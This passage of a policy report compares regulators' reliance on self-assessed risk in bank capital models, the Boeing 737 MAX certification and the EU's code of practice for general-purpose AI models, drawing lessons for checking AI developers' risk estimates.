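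Large banks gained the most. Their capital charges fell, and Behn and colleagues found that these banks expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that had not adopted their own risk models.

*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared US banks' risk estimates for loans they shared, which avoided the problem of comparing different loans. Several banks often share one large loan, called a syndicated loan, and each separately estimates the borrower's chance of default. Banks with less capital reported lower estimates for the same borrower. The pattern remained after the study allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as one bank always being more optimistic than another. It was stronger for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess.

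In a 2014 version of their paper, Plosser and Santos put the gap between banks' estimates at up to one percentage point across a whole portfolio. They also found that the estimates of banks with little capital were less closely related to the interest those banks charged. These banks apparently set prices using information they left out of their reports.

Such comparisons don't show which bank's estimate is right, and banks can disagree honestly. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large American banks and found that their estimates of default varied widely, but only a few banks' estimates were systematically high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, traced some of the variation to differences in banks' models and private information. Those differences don't easily explain why banks with less capital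 report less risk, but the two studies suggest that shading is only one cause of the variation in estimates.

### Trading losses and the London Whale

Banks use another kind of model for the bonds, shares and derivatives they trade. It estimates value-at-risk, often defined as the loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. With an accurate model, a bank's losses would therefore exceed value-at-risk on two or three days a year. Under the rules before and during the financial crisis, required capital was essentially value-at-risk times a multiplier, which rose from 3 for a bank with up to four such days in the past year to 4 for a bank with ten or more.

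This penalty could be too small to deter a bank from understating its risk. Suppose a bank's true value-at-risk is $100 million. If it reports that figure, it needs three times as much capital, or $300 million. If it reports $70 million, it needs only $210 million at first. If its gains and losses follow a bell curve, it would then have about 13 breaches a year, enough to raise the multiplier to its maximum of four. It would then need $280 million, which is still less than if it had reported the true figure. Only a further sanction, such as losing approval for the model, would leave the bank worse off for understating its risk.

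*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined breaches at large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2012. Banks had substantially more breaches in the quarter after their capital fell. In the paper's first draft, from 2014, a fall of one standard deviation in capital led to three times as many breaches.

A market crash could produce the same pattern even if banks reported honestly, because it reduces a bank's capital and makes a model built on calmer years inaccurate. To distinguish between these explanations, Begley and colleagues used a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of underreporting changes abruptly. The results at that point supported the view that banks underreported to save capital. Underreporting was also most frequent when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most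 needed accurate reports.

A new model can lower a bank's reported risk, as happened at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. Early that year its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, was building up a very large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. Rivals nicknamed the trader behind it the London Whale. In January the office exceeded its internal limit on value-at-risk. At the end of the month the bank adopted a new model, which cut the office's figure from $132 million to $66 million and brought it back within the limit. The traders kept adding to their positions, and the portfolio eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

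The bank's own review found that staff ran the model by copying data by hand between spreadsheets. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made prices look less volatile than they were. In May JPMorgan went back to the old model and raised the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the bank had told its regulator about the breach and the new model in January 2012, and the regulator had raised no concern at the time.

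The spreadsheet error may have been an honest mistake, but the office needed a lower figure to get back within its limit, so its staff had little reason to question one.

### The case for the banks' models

The fixed weights that Basel II replaced encouraged banks to lend to riskier companies. A bank needed $8 million of capital for a $100 million loan to a company whether the chance of default was 0.25% or 5%, and the riskier company would pay more interest. Under the Basel II formula, the safer loan needs $4 million and the riskier one about $12 million.

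Governments can also set fixed weights badly. European rules don't require banks to hold capital against the risk of default on bonds that eurozone governments issue in euros, but in 2012 Greece's private creditors lost more than half the face value of their bonds. Many countries try to make standard weights more precise by using credit ratings, but the agencies that issue them have conflicts of interest of their own.

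Studies showing that banks understate risk don't show that fixed risk weights are better. An estimate that is always a third too low still distinguishes a safe borrower from a risky one, which a single weight for all companies can't do. But banks with little capital understate risk the most, so capital requirements are weakest for the banks closest to failing.

### The output floor

The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes the accords, responded in 2017 with the output floor. A bank may still use approved models, but its total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standardized approach would give. If every loan in a bank's portfolio were like the $100 million loan above and had a standard weight of 100%, the bank would need at least $5.8 million of capital for each one. Lowering its estimated probability of default below about 0.55% wouldn't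 reduce that requirement any further. The floor limits what a bank can gain by understating its risk, but doesn't stop it from doing so.

The European Union has been phasing the floor in since January 2025. It stands at 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030, though concessions for some loans last longer. The United Kingdom chose to start on January 1, 2027, with a floor of 60% that also reaches 72.5% in 2030.

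In the United States, by contrast, the largest banks now calculate their capital requirements both with and without models and must meet the stricter result, as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, explains in *Regulatory Capital* (2026). In March 2026 the federal banking agencies proposed ending the use of banks' internal models for credit risk. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called this the proposal's biggest departure from the international standard and said it raises capital charges for American banks compared with foreign ones, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026).

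For trading, however, the proposal would keep the models and drop the floor. Banks would still need a supervisor's approval for each trading desk (Simpson Thacher, 2026). Michael Barr, the one Federal Reserve governor who voted against the proposals, objected that they would turn the standardized result from a floor into a cap. Using a model could then lower a bank's requirement below the standardized result but never raise it above. Suppose a bank only trades and has a standardized requirement of $100 million. If its models gave $50 million, it would have to hold $72.5 million under the Basel floor but only $50 million under the American proposal. If its models gave $130 million, it would have to hold $130 million under Basel but only $100 million under the proposal.

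The Federal Reserve scheduled its vote on the final rules for December 10, 2026, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026).

### Checking an AI developer's estimate

A supervisor can compare a bank's risk estimates with what later happens. A bank with 10,000 loans and an estimated default rate of 1% should see about 100 defaults a year, and if it sees 200 for several years, the estimate is too low. A trading model's estimates can be compared with actual gains and losses every day. Even with this evidence, supervisors approved models that understated risk. An AI regulator would have no comparable record of catastrophes against which to check a developer's estimates.

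The regulator could still check the parts of a developer's estimate that concern frequent events. Suppose a developer finds that its filters fail to stop 1 in 1,000 serious attempts to get help with a biological weapon. If it assumes 100 such attempts a year and a 1% chance that the help leads to a catastrophe, it would estimate the risk at 1 in 1,000 per year. Assuming 10 attempts instead would lower the estimate to 1 in 10,000. Outside testers could check the failure rate but not the number of attempts, so a developer could lower its estimate by changing that assumption.

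An AI developer would also have a stronger motive than a bank to produce a low risk estimate. A lower estimate reduces the capital a bank must hold, while a developer whose estimate was above the approved level might be unable to release its model at all.

A regulator could adapt the syndicated-loan comparison to AI by having several independent groups estimate the risk of the same AI model and checking whether the developer's estimate is regularly the lowest, especially when the developer is under commercial pressure. This would expose deliberately low estimates but not a mistake that all the groups shared. To address the problem seen in the London Whale case, the regulator could also require a developer that changes its method to report results from both the old and new methods for a time, which would show how much of any fall in reported risk comes from the change.

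A regulator could also adapt the output floor to AI by requiring certain safeguards for every model above a set level of capability, however low the developer's own risk estimate. Like fixed risk weights, this would burden some safe models, but it would limit how much a developer could gain from an estimate that nobody can check.

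## The Boeing 737 MAX: a manufacturer certifying on the regulator's behalf

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a design before American airlines can fly it, had approved the MAX in March 2017 after letting Boeing employees do much of the checking. Unlike Medtronic or Monsanto, Boeing gained no protection from lawsuits through the approval. The case shows that approval can fail even when the company remains fully liable.

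### One in a billion flight hours

The FAA classifies failures of an aircraft's systems by how much harm they would do, and sets a lower maximum probability for the more harmful ones. The limits below come from *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's current guidance to manufacturers. The last column applies them to a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 planes that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Failures in the fleet at that limit |
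|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 a year |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 30 a year |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, a few serious injuries or deaths | 1 in 10 million | One every 3 years |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the plane | 1 in a billion | One every 330 years |

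According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the figure of one in a billion comes from a broader goal that system failures should cause fewer than one accident per 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft could fail in about 100 ways that would each cause a fatal accident, each type of failure can account for only a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion flight hours.

Manufacturers estimate such small figures from the failure rates of parts, as with nuclear reactors. For example, if two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Because such calculations can be wrong, the FAA also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, be catastrophic.

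A system's class also determines how much proof the manufacturer needs. The manufacturer doesn't have to calculate the probability of a minor failure. For a catastrophic one, it usually needs both a calculation and engineering evidence, and the FAA may still find these insufficient. The FAA certified the MAX under older guidance, but Boeing used the same four classes.

### How Boeing classified MCAS

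The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in certain maneuvers. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The plane had two sensors to measure its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both accident flights, the sensor in use gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

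According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure. A major failure is allowed to be 10,000 times more likely than a catastrophic one, and to result from a single broken sensor. Boeing chose this class because it assumed pilots would quickly notice the stabilizer moving, correct for it with the normal controls, and switch off the stabilizer's motor if the movement continued.

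FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second for a pilot to recognize a problem and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing expected pilots to correct easily. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, the first activation lasted 10 seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found no studies that supported the FAA's timing. It cited research in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the problem.

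Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but it simulated only the stabilizer's movement. A failed sensor also makes the control column shake and sets off warnings about speed and altitude, and the NTSB found that Boeing's tests left these out. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same plane. They survived after a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognized the problem and told them to cut power to the stabilizer.

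Boeing had evidence that its assumption was wrong. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing didn't tell the FAA, though no rule required it to.

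The software also changed during certification. Boeing designed MCAS for high speeds, then in 2016 extended it to low speeds and gave it more power over the stabilizer. Boeing's pilots tried the new version in a simulator and kept the classification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software after the change. Boeing had also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would fully correct each of them, but MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

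For some less common flight conditions, Boeing classified a malfunction as hazardous, with a limit of one in 10 million hours. It assumed that a plane would be in those conditions only a thousandth of the time, so a system that failed once in 10,000 hours would meet the limit. The review objected that Boeing took this fraction from guidance meant for choosing test flights, not for calculating the risk of a failure.

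Because of how Boeing classified MCAS, the system never had to meet the one-in-a-billion limit, so Boeing didn't need the FAA to loosen it. An AI developer could similarly avoid a strict approved risk tolerance if it decided which of its models were dangerous enough for the tolerance to apply.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

Federal law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private individuals. Under the program it used for the MAX, Boeing employees checked on the agency's behalf whether the company's designs met FAA rules. The Boeing unit responsible for this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft program.

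The FAA at first let Boeing accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans itself, and it handed over more as the project went on. It initially kept the safety documents related to MCAS but later delegated those too. The review concluded that the design would probably have been safer if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS.

Boeing also had reasons to keep the FAA's attention off the software. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, if Boeing emphasized MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Staff planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. In March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the request didn't know about the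 redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Some of the employees who represented the FAA saw the danger. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly. The committee found that the 2016 concerns never reached the FAA. Under Boeing's procedures, these employees had to try to resolve problems inside the company before involving the FAA's experts.

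### The evidence of capture

The House committee's Democratic staff investigated for 18 months and obtained about 600,000 pages of records. They blamed the crashes on Boeing's technical assumptions, its managers' lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which they attributed to regulatory capture. Republicans on the committee called the staff's report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

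Some of the strongest evidence comes from surveys of Boeing and FAA staff. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who represented the FAA, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% thought it wouldn't address safety concerns. People with complaints may have been more likely to answer, but the international review, whose members included FAA staff who hadn't worked on the MAX, also reported signs of undue pressure.

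The committee also described FAA managers siding with Boeing against the FAA's own technical experts, in one case over lightning protection on the 787. For the MAX, the FAA accepted Boeing's argument that a modern system for displaying and ranking cockpit alerts would be impractical and too expensive. These decisions fit the usual meaning of capture because the officials knew about the safety concerns and still gave the company what it wanted.

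MCAS itself is a less clear example of regulatory capture. Boeing hadn't told the FAA officials who approved the manual how powerful the software was, so it misled them more than it captured them. Delegation made it easier to mislead them, because the FAA depended on people whose careers and pay Boeing controlled. Private verifiers hired by AI developers could face the same pressure.

### Criminal charges and civil lawsuits

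In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. The criminal penalty was only $243.6 million, the prosecutors' estimate of what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training for MAX pilots. In 2022 a jury acquitted the only person charged, a former chief technical pilot.

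In January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The Justice Department then found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate program to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the terms. In 2025 the department replaced the plea with a deal not to prosecute, under which Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November, though he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest.

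FAA approval didn't stop families from suing. Federal aviation law preserves other legal remedies, and in *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016) the Third Circuit held that the FAA's approval of a design doesn't preempt claims that the design was defective. In November 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the families gave up claims for punitive damages.

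Boeing has settled nearly all the civil claims on confidential terms. The first trial, in November 2025, ended in an award of $28.45 million to a victim's widower, according to La Télé's *Crash d’un 737 MAX* (2026). Juries awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo in May 2026 and $29 million to the family of Michael Ryan in August, as CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026) reports. Boeing admitted full responsibility in open court with Ryan's widow present (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*).

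Liability can compensate victims without revealing why an approval failed. Because Boeing had accepted liability, these juries decided only how much it should pay and did not need to examine how the FAA came to approve the plane. The public learned about the approval process mostly from the congressional investigation, whereas lawsuits had exposed Monsanto's emails.

### Why liability did not prevent the error

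Boeing could expect to pay heavily for a crash, and most of the cost wouldn't come from lawsuits. In January 2020 it estimated that the MAX's grounding would cost more than $18 billion. Using a second sensor would have been cheap by comparison, and Boeing's earlier version of MCAS, built for a military tanker, had compared readings from two.

One explanation is that Boeing's decision-makers didn't believe MCAS could cause a crash. Boeing would then be like the overconfident developer in the earlier worked example, which even full liability didn't deter, except that some of Boeing's employees had reason to know better.

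Boeing's managers were also under pressure to finish the MAX quickly and avoid a requirement for simulator training. Boeing was trying to catch up with a new Airbus model, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. The chief project engineer received restricted stock options after the plane's first flight, as thanks for keeping to the schedule. A manager who delayed the program would have faced the consequences right away, while the company would pay damages for a crash, perhaps years later.

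Overconfidence is a weaker explanation for what happened after the Lion Air crash. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Boeing was already working on new software, and the FAA had told pilots how to respond to the fault, so Boeing and the FAA let the plane keep flying. The Ethiopian Airlines crew did cut power to the stabilizer, but the plane was already badly out of balance. The power later appears to have come back on, and MCAS activated again.

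One failure doesn't show that liability has no effect on aircraft safety, since nobody counts the design errors that liability prevented. But the economic argument that a liability shield gives firms a reason to seek a lenient regulator explains only part of this case. Boeing had no shield and still wanted less scrutiny, because scrutiny took time and cost money.

### The case for delegation and the 2020 reforms

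Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work, because manufacturers know their aircraft best. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The safety record before the crashes was very good. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide rate of fatal airliner crashes over five years at one per 2.5 to 3 million flights, and US airlines had lost one passenger in an accident in more than a decade. The review concluded that even extensive delegation needn't compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved.

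The history of MCAS partly supports this view. Boeing's employees identified the weakness of relying on a single sensor three years before the first crash. An outside inspector who knew the plane less well might have missed it. But the employees had no safe and direct way to take the problem to the FAA.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and it penalizes managers who interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose software that can operate critical controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check the assumptions about pilots behind a critical design feature before it delegates approval of that feature. Under another part of the act, the FAA asks manufacturers in its current guidance to document how systems can fail and how long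 pilots take to respond.

The act required modern cockpit alerts on any airliner certified after December 2022, but two further versions of the MAX weren't ready by then. After Boeing lobbied for more time, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized its delegation program to make it harder to retaliate against the FAA's representatives, but that managers still had opportunities to do so.

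## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union has gone further than any American state toward approving how AI developers judge their own risks. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but sets no limit on how much risk may remain. A company can show that it complies by following a code of practice, under which it writes its own test for when a risk is acceptable. The European Commission, the EU's executive, found the code adequate in August 2025. Some American bills would accept compliance with the European rules instead of compliance with their own.

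### What a company gains by following the code

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required providers of models with systemic risk to test the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The EU AI Act's *Article 55.2* lets a provider show compliance in any of these ways:

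| Basis for compliance | Who writes it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Experts appointed by the Commission, with input from companies and others | The provider may rely on the code, but the Commission can still find a violation. |
| Harmonized standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | The law presumes that the provider complies, as far as the standard covers the duty. |
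| The provider's own method | The provider | The Commission assesses whether the method is adequate. |

A provider that follows a harmonized standard gets what lawyers call a presumption of conformity. Suppose a standard required 200 hours of outside testing for hacking ability. A provider that did this testing would be presumed to comply, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, would have to show that the provider had still broken them. A provider that did the same testing under the code would have a good argument that it complied, but no presumption. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

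The original AI Act let the Commission formally approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union". The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed that power in July 2026. According to its preamble, formal approval isn't strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. The Commission can therefore no longer offer companies this stronger official endorsement, and it has lost a possible way to extend the code to companies that refuse to sign it.

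A future harmonized standard would protect companies more than the code does, and industry might have more influence over it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) that civil society made up only 9% of the members of the body writing Europe's AI standards. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission how it monitors the body's work (Anjinho, 2025).

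### How a company decides that a risk is acceptable

The safety and security chapter lists four risks that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each one, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why that approach is good enough. It must add a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead.

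In a hypothetical example, two developers have equally capable models that could help with serious cyberattacks. The first accepts that level of capability if its filters stop 95% of dangerous requests, and the second requires 99.9%. Both have filters that stop 97%. The first can therefore release a model that lets through 30 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, while the second must improve its filters until they let through only one. The chapter gives no figure for deciding which developer is right. Companies must estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, but they may use words such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of numbers.

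The company must give the AI Office a report that justifies its decision, with its test results and at least five random samples from each relevant test. It doesn't have to wait for the office to agree. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that making companies define their tiers in advance helps because it leaves them less discretion when a release is near. A company can still change its framework, but it has to record what it changed and why, and the AI Office gets an unredacted copy.

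Some of the chapter's other requirements should weaken the ceiling effect. Companies must reassess their frameworks at least once a year and keep them at the "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going "beyond best practice". Like the ALARA duty for nuclear operators, the "state of the art" requirement becomes stricter as safety methods improve.

Companies must also have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, with two exceptions. A company that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator may proceed without one, but it must account for the extra uncertainty. A company can also skip outside testing if its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". Any model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Like the 510(k) route for medical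 devices, this exception can make products already on the market the benchmark. It should matter less for the most advanced models, since a model that is clearly more capable than the reference doesn't qualify.

### What the Commission approved

On August 1, 2025, the Commission published an opinion that the code meets the requirements of Article 53, on documentation and copyright, and Article 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed the code separately. The Commission concluded that the code covers the subjects the law requires, but it did not approve any company's framework, acceptance criteria or model.

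The Commission's endorsement of the code is weaker than either kind of ratification because it covers only general instructions for writing a method. A developer could tell a court that it had followed a code the Commission endorsed, but not that any official had judged its remaining risk acceptable.

The code may also require less than the act in places. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry after a member of the European Parliament complained about the rules on energy use. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, the act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy used to develop a model, while the code allegedly exempts them in some circumstances. The question of whether the code requires less than the act would also arise for catastrophic risk if the AI Office decided that a signatory's acceptance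 criteria were too loose for Article 55.

### Who wrote the code and who took part

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts in September 2024 to lead the drafting. They included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist well known for warning about catastrophic AI risks. The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025, then missed the act's deadline of May 2. The Commission received the final text on July 10, 2025. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), it credited input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

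Those stakeholders took part on unequal terms. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, drew on confidential lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. It reported that companies that develop large models had dedicated workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees.

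About 350 other organizations had no access to these workshops, and sources told the investigators that they never received the promised minutes. In the general meetings, they could submit questions through an online platform and vote on other people's, but they couldn't unmute themselves or comment in writing. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said the organizers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

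The EU AI Act itself treats model providers differently from other groups. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society groups, academics and others may "support the process". Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the process could be seen as a compromise, since the act didn't require the Commission to include civil society.

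### What changed between drafts

The clearest change that companies had asked for concerned discrimination. The second draft put "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that every provider had to assess. Google and Microsoft both argued, in identical wording, that it belonged among the optional risks, and the experts moved it there in the third draft. A provider would then have to consider it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

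The final version partly reversed this. Discrimination is still not one of the four risks that every signatory must examine. But signatories must now also list other possible systemic risks, and discrimination is one of the examples they have to consider. They then decide for themselves whether any risk on the list is systemic.

The copyright rules also became weaker. The second draft would have required companies to run copyright checks on datasets they got from others. After Google and Microsoft objected, the third draft reduced this to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

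Companies had less success resisting outside testing. A person at a nonprofit told the investigators that the industry had opposed external evaluation, though much less strongly than it opposed the copyright rules. The third draft called for outsiders to assess a model's systemic risks, including by testing the model. The final text keeps the requirement for outside testing before release but leaves the overall risk assessment to the company.

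Throughout the drafting, the experts left each provider to write its own acceptance criteria. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported no lobbying on this point. Companies had little reason to lobby, because the approach resembles the frameworks that OpenAI and others had already published. The code adds duties to justify the criteria, include a safety margin and report to a regulator, but a company that already had a framework could keep its own standard for how much risk is acceptable.

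### The accusations and the replies

The investigators concluded that large technology companies had used "structural advantages" to weaken the code. They also criticized the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. The lead firm, Wavestone, was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. Another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which works closely with several model providers. The third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, was a think tank whose paying members included Google, Meta and Microsoft.

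According to insiders, the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarized written comments for the drafters. This could have influenced which arguments the drafters noticed, but the investigators found no example of a consultant changing the text in a client's favor. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups announced a complaint to the Ombudsman in June 2025.

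Members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission in March 2025 that drafts of the code were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* says that a few leading American companies had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest version near the end of the drafting.

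In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Kroet (2025) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had an equal chance to take part through the same channels. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), whose introduction lists workshops for providers as a separate source of feedback.

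The experts who led work on the safety chapter didn't mention the investigation in their July 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They described several rounds of comments from providers, civil society and independent experts, along with "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. They called the result the best framework of its kind in the world.

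Companies saw the process differently from the campaigners. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. They did in number of organizations, but not in access. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft argued that the code went beyond the act. Wavestone declined to discuss its work for the AI Office, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two consultancies didn't respond to the investigators.

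### Influence or capture?

The record shows that companies influenced the code. They had better access than their critics, and in the third draft the drafters adopted positions that Google and Microsoft had argued for. The two companies' identical wording about discrimination is strong evidence that they coordinated, but it doesn't prove that the drafters moved that risk because of the companies.

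The companies also had a reasonable legal argument. The act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Large-scale discrimination arguably does not fit that definition, because a small, old model that sorts job applications can cause it too. The drafters could therefore have agreed with the companies on the merits. Showing capture would require evidence that officials put the companies' interests ahead of the public's. The investigation contains nothing as clear as the case of the FAA managers who sided with Boeing against their own experts.

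The evidence for capture is even weaker on catastrophic risk. The four risks in the final text include those that most concern people worried about AI catastrophes, and companies failed to get outside testing removed. The lobbying papers quoted in the investigation deal mainly with discrimination and copyright.

However, companies had an unusual source of power because the code is voluntary, so they could refuse to sign it, which they couldn't do with a law. The drafters knew this while they were writing the code. Meta had threatened not to sign, and Google had cast doubt on whether it would. One civil society participant told the investigators that if the companies refused, the code would be a "joke", so the drafters had to give them "enough to get them to sign".

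Politics also affected the code. The US government sent the Commission a letter opposing it. The Commission wanted to cut regulation to make Europe more competitive, and in February 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised that the code would add no "extra burden". As with the American radiation rules, a standard can become looser because elected governments want it to, even if companies would have failed to loosen it on their own.

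### Who signed and how the EU enforces the rules

EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* names three of the largest signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM, Cohere, ServiceNow, the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, and some smaller companies also signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was listed as a signatory that August. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the act, but they must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

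The Commission could not enforce these duties during the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, examine models, order recalls and impose fines, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine, so signing could reduce the penalty, though it gives no immunity.

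The powers were four months old in December 2026, and it was not yet clear how strictly the Commission would judge a signatory's acceptance criteria. That may depend on staffing. The experts who wrote the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to recruit more like a technology company. Without enough specialists, the AI Office could rely on developers' judgment as heavily as the FAA relied on Boeing's.

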